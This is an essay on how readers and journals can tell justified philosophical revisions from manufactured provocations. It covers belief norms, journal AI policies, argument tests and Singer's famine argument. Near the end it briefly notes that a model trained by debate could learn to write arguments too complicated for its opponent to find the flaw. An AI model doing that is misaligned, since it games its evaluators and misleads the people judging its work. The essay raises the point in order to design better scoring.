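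Buckwalter (2022), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, draws the opposite lesson from Bragg. He thinks that the private remark shows Bragg accepting that he should claim no more than he believed, and notes that Bragg hedged in at least some of his papers. Buckwalter defends a norm on which researchers should believe their central claims, including the thesis, the main evidence and their descriptions of other people's views. He surveyed nobody, and notes that no one has systematically investigated whether researchers accept such a norm. His case rests on its likely effects:

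- People form beliefs in response to evidence, so a claim its author believes is at least slightly more likely to be true than one she does not.
- An author who must believe her thesis has a reason to weaken it until it fits her evidence.
- Readers and referees can assume that authors are sincere, which saves them from checking every citation and guarding against hoaxes.
- Researchers already publish far more papers than anyone can read, so journals lose little by keeping to those whose authors believe them.

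The norm still allows authors to write about startling ideas. Buckwalter imagines two researchers with the same imperfect evidence that the universe is a computer simulation. The less careful one publishes the claim that we live in a simulation, while the more careful one claims only that the evidence strongly suggests it. Similarly, someone who doubts that every promise is a lie could argue that promises and lies have more in common than people think. But this weaker claim would surprise nobody, so an author who wants credit for surprise has a reason not to make it.

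Plakias doubts that journals and readers reward such caution. An article putting the chance that we live in a simulation at about 50–50 got attention, but she points out that others had already made the bolder claims. Buckwalter replies that the article appeared in *Scientific American*, and that it's unclear how often brash claims do better. He also suspects that researchers often advocate a claim to gain credit or advance their careers, so he thinks advocacy may need a belief norm even more than evidential claims do.

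In *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe*, Sarıhan (2022) objects to authors hiding their doubts about the claims they defend. He argues that an author's lack of belief is irrelevant only if she cannot explain it or if it comes from a general attitude, such as doubt about all philosophy. Usually she has noticed some weakness in the evidence. If she then defends the claim without qualification, she withholds from her readers a philosophical reason to doubt it.

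This objection is strong against an author who picked a thesis for its effect. He has probably tried several versions of the argument and knows where each is weakest, while his readers have to find the weak step themselves. The objection is much weaker against Rayna, who has no specific reason for doubt to report. Requiring authors to disclose their reasons for doubt would therefore handle both cases better than requiring them to believe their claims. Kant accepted neither of his opposed arguments about whether the world had a beginning, but he told his readers so and explained what he thought was wrong with both.

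### What sincerity tells a reader

The earlier example of the referee shows how much a belief norm might help. She passed 230 papers with surprising theses, of which 40 were true and 190 were false. Suppose authors believe 90 per cent of the true theses they defend and 60 per cent of the false ones. If they withdrew every paper they did not believe, 36 true theses and 114 false ones would remain, so the share of true ones would rise from 17 to 24 per cent. Only 4 of the 80 withdrawn theses, or 5 per cent, would be true, so a reader would learn more from finding out that an author does not believe a thesis than from finding out that he does.

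These figures are invented, and they assume that authors' beliefs depend on something besides the wish to publish. Plakias cites experimental evidence of advocacy bias, in which people who have to defend a position become more convinced of it and worse at noticing its flaws. Brennan had the impression that this happens to philosophers who argue for surprising conclusions. An author may therefore choose a thesis for its effect and sincerely believe it by the time he submits the paper. If writing a defence led authors to also believe 90 per cent of the false theses, they would believe 36 true theses and 171 false ones, and the share of true ones would still be 17 per cent.

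Sincerity is therefore a poor way to separate justified revisions of common sense from manufactured provocations. A sincere author can defend a startling thesis with an argument nobody would accept for an ordinary one. An author can also find a good reply to an objection to a theory she rejects. In one of Plakias's original cases, a philosopher rejects non-naturalism, the view that moral facts are not part of the natural world, but publishes a reply she finds compelling to one of its critics. Buckwalter would allow this too, provided she claims only to have answered the critic. A reader can judge the reply without knowing what she believes.

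### Schwitzgebel on human authorship

A language model may have no beliefs about promises, so readers of machine-written philosophy cannot rely on the author's sincerity. In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel argued that they lose more than that. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes him on why he does not want machine-written emails about philosophy and why he thinks journals should reject machine-written papers.

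Schwitzgebel says that readers with unlimited time and understanding could judge every argument by its content. In practice they have to decide what to read, how far to trust the details and when to look for independent sources, and any evidence about an argument's quality helps. He thinks that human experts currently think better than language models, and that an expert's choice of words reflects distinctions she may not know she is making. Expert authorship is therefore some evidence that a text deserves attention, even if a model could have produced exactly the same text. Frances's example of Holmes and the butler is similar.

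Schwitzgebel does not think an expert can restore this evidence by reading and approving a machine's draft. A reader can easily let an approximate word pass because, unlike a writer, they don't have to look for the right one. A slightly wrong word can matter a great deal in a startling argument. For example, the claim that a promise "asserts" a future action may look harmless, but a promise can be a lie only if it asserts something.

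A contributor to the discussion on Daily Nous had asked Claude to continue some half-written papers, and sometimes found some of its reasoning hard to follow. If a human had written the passage, they would have assumed that it made sense and was worth the effort, but they had no such confidence in Claude. Readers of surprising philosophy need that confidence more than most, because a good argument for a strange conclusion is often hard to follow at first.

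The argument depends on the claim that experts think better than models, which one commenter disputed and which may not stay true. It also applies only to experts, so a reader learns much less from knowing that a human wrote a paper than from knowing that a respected colleague did.

### Whether publication makes authorship irrelevant

On Daily Nous, Dale Miller accepted that human authorship is useful evidence about an unpublished paper found online. But he thinks publication in *Ethics*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, is such strong evidence of quality that authorship hardly matters. Another contributor replied that published papers vary dramatically in quality, even in top journals, and that authors have usually thought about their topics far more deeply than referees.

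Whether Miller is right depends on how good the referees are and on what people submit. Suppose half of the human papers and a tenth of the machine-written ones are good, and the referee passes 80 per cent of good papers and 20 per cent of bad ones. A paper she passes then has an 80 per cent chance of being good if a person wrote it and a 31 per cent chance if a machine did. Authorship would matter much less if she hardly ever passed a bad paper, and not at all if the same share of papers in both groups were good.

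Others replied that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. Schwitzgebel agrees, but says readers still have to decide which arguments to examine. Matthew Braham cited a recent case in which Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about certain systems of polynomials. Mathematicians set about checking it, and Braham asked why philosophers shouldn't do the same. Patrick Lin answered that philosophers usually have no comparable way to check an answer. He also worries that people with language models can produce weak arguments faster than anyone can respond, and thinks it reasonable to save time by skipping anything a machine helped write.

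Braham is right that philosophers can check some results, such as a proof that two principles are inconsistent, but checking takes time, even in mathematics. Kenny Easwaran recalled talking to someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of open problems that people cared about, but the person considered only about ten worth reading. Readers trying to find those ten would welcome any evidence about where to look.

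### When cover letters became cheap

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied a written signal that language models had made easy to produce. They used a language model to measure how closely job applications were tailored to each job on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for individual projects. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before such models became available, but not afterwards.

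Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market, based on Spence's idea that workers reveal their ability through effort, and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 per cent less often than in the market before language models, and workers in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. The change in what employers would pay comes from the data, but the hiring figures depend on the model's assumptions.

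The result applies best when an editor or reader is deciding whether to look at a paper. Polished prose and a well-organised bibliography used to suggest that the author had worked hard, as a tailored cover letter did, but a model can now produce both. The result applies less well to readers who go on to study the argument, because the paper contains what they want to assess, whereas an employer wants a cover letter only for what it reveals about the worker.

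Editors who no longer trust good writing as a signal could give more weight to an author's reputation, which would hurt unknown authors. In a discussion on Leiter Reports' *A Public Choice Analysis of the New AI Policy* (2026), one contributor said that a pledge not to use AI carries weight only if the reader knows the person making it. Another thought that people who distrust AI would come to favour well-known scholars even more than they already do.

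### The case for publishing machine-written papers

In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that if a model writes an excellent philosophy paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it. They think journals exist mainly to spread excellent philosophy. In their main example, Bob wakes to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep, and sends it to a journal with a letter explaining what happened. The editors accept the paper before reading the letter. Eva, Hadsell and Huitt suspect most people would say the editors should still publish it.

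The example works because the editors already know that the paper is excellent. Schwitzgebel is mostly concerned with readers who do not yet know whether a paper is excellent, so someone could accept much of both arguments. The editors would have a harder decision if Bob sent them 500 papers from the same night.

Eva and colleagues anticipate that problem and propose a Sponsorship Model, in which one or more people would have to check a machine-written paper, submit it openly as machine-written and vouch for it. Journals would also limit the number of these papers, for example by letting each philosopher sponsor only one a year. A sponsor who can vouch for only one paper has a reason to choose carefully, so the limit would partly make up for the effort that the language model saved. It would not remove Schwitzgebel's worry that people approve sentences they would not have written.

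Some philosophers deny that journals exist mainly to circulate work. Inframethodology (2026), a blog about academic writing, argues that good ideas spread anyway through drafts, seminars and emails. The philosopher N. Ángel Pinillos asks what we would think of a medical journal that rejected the cure for a deadly disease because a machine had found it. In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, Bloom uses this example to argue that scholars ought to use AI if it could improve their papers. Some philosophers replied to Pinillos that philosophy is more like a conversation or a game. A contributor to Leiter Reports (2026) compares it to literature, where the origin of ideas and the way the author expresses them are crucial.

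Both sides have a point. Readers would want to know about a proof that two moral beliefs nearly everyone holds are inconsistent, no matter who or what found it. But many startling theses invite people to reconsider how they live, and a reader may reasonably want to ask whether the author has tried living by them.

### Journal policies

In December 2025, the journal *Ethics* announced that its editors will not consider papers that an AI wrote or co-wrote, because an AI cannot take responsibility for its assertions (Daily Nous, *Ethics Announces AI Policy*). Authors who include machine-generated text or objections must disclose which tools they used and how, and may have to find the human source of an idea the machine repeated. The editors may value a paper less if its ideas did not originate with the author. Referees may not use AI to write any part of a report. Douglas Portmore, the editor-in-chief,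 said that authors may still use a chatbot to polish their own sentences.

Other journals have different rules on AI use. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* requires authors to confirm that generative AI contributed nothing to the content, style or citations of their papers. The Open Library of Humanities' *AI policy* forbids authors from having a machine generate their entire main argument, but allows machine translation. The European Journal of Analytic Philosophy's *Norms for publishing with AI* is more permissive and mainly calls for disclosure. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, finds near-unanimous agreement among journals that an AI cannot be an author.

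In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Goldstein says in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. The journal named only him as the author and mentioned Claude in the acknowledgements. Svensson (2026) reports in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* that Brennan, who edits the journal, explained that its publisher does not allow an AI as co-author.

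In August the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored articles. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes Seth Lazar, an associate editor, who said that journals spread knowledge and identify talented researchers. He argued that people have many other ways to share knowledge but few other ways to identify talent. This is a reason to reject a machine-written paper even if its thesis is true and its argument is excellent.

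Editors cannot easily enforce any of these rules. Eli Alshanetsky, who agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's words, argued on Daily Nous that without a public method of verification, a ban depends on pledges and referees' guesses. An editor can prove plagiarism by finding the source, but a machine-written paper usually has no single source. Another contributor cited research by He and Bu in which only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed any use of AI. One editor quoted in the Open Library of Humanities' *AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report 16.1.26* (2026) asked how editors could tell where a text came from, and admitted that a machine had written part of their own note.

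AI-written papers may become easier to detect. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, describes a preprint whose authors claim that the newest models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. An editor would still need to know how often a model wrongly flags human work. Suppose it flags 90 of 100 machine-written papers and 2 per cent of 900 human ones. Then people wrote 18 of the 108 flagged papers, or one in six. The model would also have to handle papers like Goldstein's, which a person and a machine wrote together.

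The same models can often identify the human author. The best one in the preprint named the reviewer of 56 per cent of private peer reviews. If models can do this for submissions too, a referee who uses one to check that a human wrote a startling paper may also learn whether the author is famous.

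## How can a reader tell a justified revision from a manufactured provocation?

A reader who can learn little from an author's name or sincerity has to examine the argument. She wants to know whether she is looking at a justified revision, where the reasons against an intuition are stronger than the reasons for keeping it, or a manufactured provocation, where the author chose a startling thesis for its effect and found an argument afterwards. Seven questions can help:

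1. Is the thesis still surprising once its ambiguous words have a fixed meaning?
2. Which premise conflicts with the intuition, and is it more plausible than the intuition?
3. Can anyone explain why people would have the intuition if it were wrong?
4. Does the same form of argument support an absurd conclusion, or the opposite thesis?
5. Would the argument impress anyone if its conclusion were ordinary?
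6. How many theses and arguments did the author try?
7. Does the author say what the thesis costs and what would count against it?

Good arguments sometimes fail one of these tests, and bad arguments can pass several.

### Theses with two meanings

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, Shackel (2005) calls a mildly ambiguous statement a "Troll's Truism" when its trivially true reading makes an exciting but false one seem credible. For example, "Reality is a social construction" can mean that people learn their concepts and many of their beliefs from others, which is true but unsurprising. It can also be read as the exciting but false claim that mountains exist only because people agree that they do.

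A whole theory can work the same way. Shackel compares such a theory to a motte-and-bailey castle, which had a cramped stone tower (the motte) beside a pleasant but weakly defended enclosure (the bailey). The owners lived in the enclosure, retreated to the tower when attackers came, and moved back afterwards. Similarly, a philosopher may propose an exciting doctrine, defend only a dull one under criticism, and return to the exciting one when the critics have gone.

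Shackel exposes this by substituting the definition for the word. Michel Foucault wrote that truth is already power, but also that "truth" is to be understood as a system of ordered procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel puts that definition in place of the word, Foucault's remarks become fairly ordinary observations about institutions. If Foucault instead meant to say what truth is, Shackel thinks he was wrong. Ptolemy's society produced the statement that the Sun goes round the Earth, so on that theory the statement was true, and the Sun really did go round the Earth. Shackel chose his examples from writers he wanted to ridicule, and Foucault's admirers may dispute his reading, but anyone can use the substitution without sharing his opinion of postmodernism.

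The test can mislead when a good theory changes the meaning of a word. The surprising part of Einstein's theory was that physicists could do without the older notion of simultaneity, which didn't depend on a frame of reference. A reader in 1905 who replaced "simultaneous" with "simultaneous in a given frame of reference" might have missed this and concluded that Einstein had merely changed the subject.

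### Finding the premise that conflicts

Once the reader knows what the conclusion means, she can write out the argument in steps and look for the one that contradicts her intuition. She can then ask whether she has more reason to believe that step or the intuition, as Moore did with his pencil. This is easier than weighing the intuition against a whole essay. If the intuition conflicts only with several premises together, as in population ethics, she has to consider them as a group.

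This comparison goes wrong if the reader makes it too early. The principle that people should do whatever produces the most good sounds harmless until someone applies it to a surgeon who could kill one patient to save five. A reader who rated the principle before thinking of this case would have rated it too highly. It is safer to rate each premise both before and after seeing what follows from it. If the rating drops, looking for a reason helps her avoid rejecting a good premise only because she dislikes its implications.

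### Debunking arguments

Someone who asks people to give up an intuition should ideally explain how those people came to have it. The gambler who thinks tails is due, for example, has confused a long-run average with a rule about the next toss. An argument that undermines a belief by explaining it in this way is called a debunking argument. Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, describes the common pattern as a move from what does or doesn't explain a mental state to a negative assessment of that state. Philosophers have made such arguments against beliefs about colour, causation, religion, ordinary objects and many other subjects.

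The best-known examples concern evolution and value. Darwin speculated that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that natural selection favoured whatever values helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were true. She compares this to believing that Hayes was the twentieth American president only because a hypnotist planted the belief.

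The main objection is that this undermines too much. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, sets out one version of the argument as follows:

1. Evolution has influenced our beliefs about value.
2. So we have no good reason to think that those beliefs are true.
3. If we have no good reason to think that a belief is true, we cannot rationally keep it.
4. So we cannot rationally keep our beliefs about value.

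Most people would say they have an excellent reason to think pain is bad, because of how it feels. Street replies that this assumes the beliefs in question, and that a good reason would have to be independent of them. Vavova applies the same requirement to perception. We can check our eyes against our ears, but if we have to set aside everything we learned through our senses, we have nothing left to check them with. The requirement would undermine all our beliefs, including the belief in evolution that the argument started from.

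A debunker can avoid this by offering positive evidence that a particular belief is mistaken. Vavova thinks this is the right way to understand debunking arguments that rely on scientific findings, although she has little hope for the evolutionary ones. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, raises a related problem for philosophers who use evolution against only some moral intuitions. Such arguments tend to spread to all beliefs about value, and even if something stops them short of that, they lead to a much more radical revision than their users intended. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* also points out that a purely causal explanation of moral beliefs is incomplete if people hold some of them partly because they recognised good reasons for them, as they do in mathematics.

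A reader should check whether the explanation of people's mistake discredits their intuition without equally discrediting the premises of the argument against it. But a true thesis may appear long before a good explanation of the mistake. Copernicus could not explain satisfactorily why people on a moving Earth feel no motion, because physicists did not yet understand inertia.

### Parallel arguments

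In the eleventh century Anselm argued that God exists because God is the greatest conceivable thing, and something that exists in reality is greater than something that exists only in the mind. A monk named Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists. A parallel like this can show that an argument contains a mistake without showing where it is. The argument about Aunt Dahlia's infallible beliefs fails in much the same way, because an equally valid argument about an infallible uncle can lead to the opposite conclusion.

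The reader can also spend half an hour trying to defend the opposite thesis. If she produces something just as persuasive, the persuasiveness of the original was not much evidence for its thesis. But if she fails, this may be because she is less skilled than the author.

A parallel argument can mislead if it differs from the original in a way that matters. Anselm's defenders answer the parallel argument for a greatest conceivable island by saying that no such island is possible, because someone could always add another palm tree. A parallel argument can also mislead when its conclusion looks absurd but is true. The pairing principle, by which there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, also implies that there are as many fractions as whole numbers, even though infinitely many fractions lie between 0 and 1. Mathematicians accept both results, though someone might have offered the second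 as a refutation of the principle.

### Ordinary conclusions, earlier attempts and stated costs

A reader can test how much of her admiration is for the argument by imagining that everybody already accepted the conclusion. This test has no particular source and follows from what a manufactured provocation is. People tend to be careless when checking arguments for familiar conclusions, so she should ask whether a hostile referee would find a mistake rather than whether the argument feels convincing. The test is unfair to Zeno's argument about Achilles, which matters only because its conclusion is plainly false. An argument can also pass the test and still leave a startling thesis improbable, if theses of that kind are rarely true.

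The number of attempts matters because the best of ten arguments for a false thesis will often look convincing. But the count can mislead. If a careful author rewrites one argument ten times to meet ten objections, her last draft deserves more trust than her first. And if fifty philosophers each try one argument for the same thesis, readers may hear only about the most striking of the fifty, even though each philosopher tried just once. Readers learn more by asking why an author dropped earlier attempts, and whether she was looking for mistakes or for an effect.

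An author who admits what counts against her thesis makes it easier to criticise, whether or not she believes it. Lewis did this when he accepted the incredulous stare as a point against his own theory. But such admissions are also becoming easy to make, because a language model can add a paragraph of limitations to any essay in seconds. Good papers can leave them out. Gettier's three-page paper on knowledge did not discuss what would change his mind.

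### The promise example

"Every promise is a lie, because to promise is to assert a future one cannot know" contains this argument:

1. A person who promises to do something asserts that she will do it.
2. Nobody can know what she will do in the future.
3. A person who asserts something she does not know is lying.
4. So every promise is a lie.

The argument is valid, but its third step is false. Lying normally means saying something one believes to be false, usually to deceive. A traveller who reads an old timetable and says that the train leaves at six does not know that it does, but he is not lying. It is much more plausible that he is honest than that every assertion without knowledge is a lie.

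An author could rescue the third step by using "lie" for any assertion made without certainty. Substituting that definition, as Shackel does with Foucault, turns the thesis into the unsurprising claim that every promise is an assertion about the future made without certainty. The word "know" has a similar problem. In the ordinary sense, people often know what they will do tomorrow, so the second step is false. If knowledge requires complete certainty, the second step is true, but then people also know very little about the past, and nearly everything they say would be a lie.

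The best defence of the thesis might appeal to Timothy Williamson's view that people should assert only what they know. On that view, someone who makes a promise without knowing that she will keep it has broken a rule of assertion. But the traveller has broken the same rule, and he hasn't lied. The defence also assumes that a promise is an assertion, which is doubtful. J. L. Austin pointed out that to say "I promise" is to take on an obligation rather than to describe anything.

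The thesis also fails the other tests. The author could not support it by saying that people fail to notice the lies because society depends on trusting promises, since people would trust promises just as much if most of them were honest. The same form of argument would also prove that every weather forecast is a lie. An equally neat argument is easy to write for nearly the opposite claim: "No promise is a lie, because to lie is to describe the world falsely, and to promise is not to describe it at all." This is wrong too, since a swindler who promises to repay a loan without intending to is surely lying.

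If everybody already thought promises were lies, the clause after the comma would look like a confusion of ignorance with dishonesty. The sentence also follows a reusable template. Twenty everyday acts, such as giving and apologising, combined with twenty faults, such as boasting and threatening, yield 400 sentences of the form "Every gift is a threat". If one in a hundred sounds deep, the author has four to choose from. The sentence also omits the thesis's main drawback, which is that "lie" would no longer distinguish a swindler from a reliable friend.

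A better question is how couples can sincerely promise to stay together for life when they know that many marriages end in divorce. A philosopher who answered it might say something original about promising without calling the couples' vows lies.

### Singer on distance

Peter Singer wrote his article on famine in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. The article, reproduced in full on Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, starts from the premise that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. Singer adds that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it means getting muddy.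 The principle does not mention distance, and Singer claims it makes no moral difference whether the person in need is ten yards or ten thousand miles away. He concludes that people in rich countries act wrongly when they buy clothes they don't need instead of giving the money to famine relief.

The claim about distance has a clear meaning. In *The new problem of distance in morality*, Kamm (2012) describes the usual question as whether, all else being equal, we have a stronger duty to aid strangers just because they are near us. Singer says no, though he accepts that distance can affect how well we know what people need and how reliably we can help them. In this form, the claim is much less startling than his conclusion about clothes. Singer (2004) wrote in *Outsiders* that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed it, although Frances Kamm had already done so in print.

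Singer states his principle about preventing harm separately from his claim about distance, and he warns that the principle's uncontroversial appearance is deceptive. A reader can therefore accept what he says about distance and reject the rest. This gives a reader less reason to suspect him of using a dull claim about distance to make an exciting claim about charity look safe.

Singer defends the claim about distance surprisingly briefly, saying that any principle of impartiality, universalizability or equality forbids us to discriminate against people merely because they are far away. But a rule that everyone has a stronger duty to those near them applies to everybody alike, so it is universal. To exclude it, Singer needs the stronger principle that location never matters in itself, which is nearly what he set out to show. The same appeal to impartiality might seem to imply that parents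 owe their own children no more than they owe strangers. Singer could answer that being someone's parent is a relationship, unlike being ten yards away. That is a good answer, but it relies on a judgement about which differences matter.

Following J. O. Urmson, Singer suggests that people think of famine relief as optional because societies need their members to obey rules against killing and stealing, but can survive if nobody helps outsiders. This may be true, but societies also benefit when people rescue drowning children. If an intuition's usefulness to society discredits it, then the intuition that we should save the child in the pond is discredited too.

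Hartford (2021) makes a narrower suggestion in *Fellow Strangers*, distinguishing whether an act is wrong from how much we should blame the person who did it. Someone who walks past a drowning child shows more indifference to others than someone who deletes an email asking for $50 to save a child in Yemen, even if both acts are equally wrong. If Hartford is right, people's sense that nearness matters may be accurate about blame but mistaken about duty. This would explain the intuition without discrediting our moral judgements in general.

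#### Kamm's reply

Kamm gives the strongest reply to the claim about distance, and the lecture notes *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* set it out in detail. She imagines a visitor to a foreign country who can save one drowning child by putting $500 into a machine that operates rescue equipment. In one case, the visitor is walking past a pond and sees children drowning in it. In the other, the visitor knows that children are drowning in a distant part of the country. Kamm thinks the visitor has a stronger duty in the near case.

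Kamm also suggests why this might be so. Morality permits people to give their own interests more weight than an impartial observer would. Perhaps someone who uses this permission must in return take special care of what is associated with her, including the area around her. If so, distance could matter morally, and Singer's short defence does not rule this out.

The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann tested Kamm's cases on ordinary people. Participants felt slightly more obliged to help in the near case, but apparently because the visitor learned of the suffering more directly. When the researchers kept directness the same, distance made no difference. This weakens Kamm's argument, which relied on the intuition being about nearness. It does not prove Singer right, since distance could matter even if people's judgements don't respond to it. Kamm's theory could still be correct,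 but she presents it only as a possibility, and it now has little support from intuition.

#### Timmerman's reply

Other critics accept the claim about distance but attack how Singer uses it. In *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, Timmerman says that most philosophers reject Singer's conclusion, and that many do so only because it seems too demanding, which does not refute his argument. Timmerman instead offers a parallel case in which hackers take $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes until she goes to the bank. On the way she passes hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child she could save in about five minutes. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

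Singer's principle requires Lisa to keep rescuing children until she has little more than the basic necessities, and never to rebuild her life. Timmerman thinks that she is allowed to stop early and go to the theatre at least once in the next eighty years. If he is right, the principle is false. A defender of Singer might dismiss intuitions about such a strange case, but Timmerman replies that the intuition about the single pond would then be equally suspect.

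This is a strong reply to Singer's first version of the principle. His weaker version requires people to prevent something very bad only when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Lisa's case is less damaging to that version, because a lifetime without theatre, books or a home of one's own might count as a significant loss. Singer believes even the weaker version would change our lives fundamentally, but how much it requires depends on what counts as significant.

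Singer does fairly well on the remaining tests. He imagines a society in which nobody is allowed to have more than enough while others have less than they need, and notes that a proposal to give away half one's income might seem narrow-minded there. The pond example would still be a good argument in that society, though his few sentences on distance would probably attract no attention. Nobody knows how many examples he tried before the pond. But his critics have had half a century to try objections, so it isn't very surprising that some look convincing.

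Singer also says openly that his conclusion must stand, "however strange it appears", unless someone rejects the principle or finds a mistake in the argument. The argument has changed how some people live. Giving What We Can counts 11,083 people who have pledged a tenth of their income, although Singer's principle would require most of them to give more.

### Scoring rules

A prize committee, a journal or a company training a language model could turn some of these tests into rules.

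Judges can score an argument's strength separately from its surprise. Cooper and colleagues have tried something close to this. None of their seven scales measures surprise, and their raters agreed with one another reasonably well. The raters found it hard to decide whether a fault should count against strength or centrality, so the researchers used only the product of those two scores. In one of their measures, if a rater found a critique very unclear, the researchers ignored all her other scores except the overall one. A prize committee could adopt the same rule to stop obscure essays from getting the benefit of the doubt. Nobody has tested whether scoring strength separately makes judges less impressed by surprise.

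The committee would also have to combine the scores sensibly. Suppose one essay gets 0.8 for strength and 0.4 for originality, and another gets 0.3 and 0.95. The second essay, though weaker, wins if the judges add the scores (1.25 to 1.2) but loses if they multiply them (0.285 to 0.32). Setting a minimum score for strength would be simpler. Judges should not give separate points for surprise, since they can assess originality by asking specialists what is new.

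**One test is to hide the conclusion where possible.** This is only a proposal in philosophy, but some psychology journals do something similar by accepting studies based on their question and methods, before anyone knows the results. A philosophical argument usually reveals its conclusion, but a judge could still rate the premises one at a time in random order. Most people would reject "a person who asserts something she does not know is lying" if they saw it alone. However, they would probably accept Singer's principle too readily, because they would not see what it demands. The judges should therefore rate the premises again once they know the conclusion, and explain any change.

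**Requiring the best objection.** An author could submit the strongest objection she knows, with her reply. A judge who had not seen it would write one independently, and a third person would decide whether the author had avoided a better one. This too is a proposal. Cooper and colleagues stress that the force of an objection depends on what the author has already said. For example, utilitarianism's difficulty with infinite amounts of well-being is a serious problem for the theory, but nearly irrelevant to an author who has limited her theory to finite cases. A judge who recognises only stock objections would miss this difference.

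A developer could train models by having one attack another's arguments. Cooper and colleagues note that researchers have studied debates between models in theory and in experiments on questions with known answers. Those results may not carry over to philosophy, where a judge has no known answer to check against. A model could also learn to write arguments so complicated that its opponent can't find the mistake, which is partly why Cooper and colleagues included a score for clarity.

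Readers can judge an argument better if they know how many attempts it took to produce. The AI Philosophy Competition, whose results are not out yet, collects some of this information by asking entrants how they produced their essays. Entrants could understate how many drafts they discarded, but the organisers could ask for complete records of their conversations with the model. Developers already have such records. If a model writes 100 arguments and two are strong, they should report two in a hundred, not the quality of the best one. They should also score every argument during training, because rewarding only the best attempt does nothing to discourage the 98 bad ones.

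### Rejecting true conclusions

Strict rules would also exclude some justified revisions. Suppose that a justified revision has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the seven tests, a provocation has a 50 per cent chance, and the results are independent. A journal receives 50 justified revisions and 950 provocations. What it accepts depends on how many failures it allows:

| Failed tests allowed | Justified revisions accepted | Provocations accepted | Share justified |
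|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 7 | 76% |
| One | 43 | 59 | 42% |
| Two | 49 | 215 | 18% |

The strictest rule produces the most reliable journal, but it rejects more than half of the justified revisions. These figures are invented, and in practice the tests overlap. An argument that confuses two meanings of a word will probably also fail when someone tries the same reasoning on an absurd conclusion, so each further test would separate good arguments from bad ones less well than the table suggests.

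The losses would not fall evenly either. Readers who would lose money or status if they accepted a conclusion have a motive to find fault with the argument. An eighteenth-century slave-owner who read an argument against slavery might have sincerely judged its premises less plausible than his right to his property. He would have needed to ask why he had that intuition, and the obvious answer was that he profited from slavery. Readers of Singer who would rather keep their money should ask themselves the same question, though the answer would not show that Singer is right.

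The best rule depends on what happens to the arguments it rejects. An author can send a paper rejected by one journal to another with different referees. But if a developer trains a widely used model to avoid every argument that fails a test, all its users will miss the same true conclusions. It would be safer to have the model present such an argument along with the test it failed.
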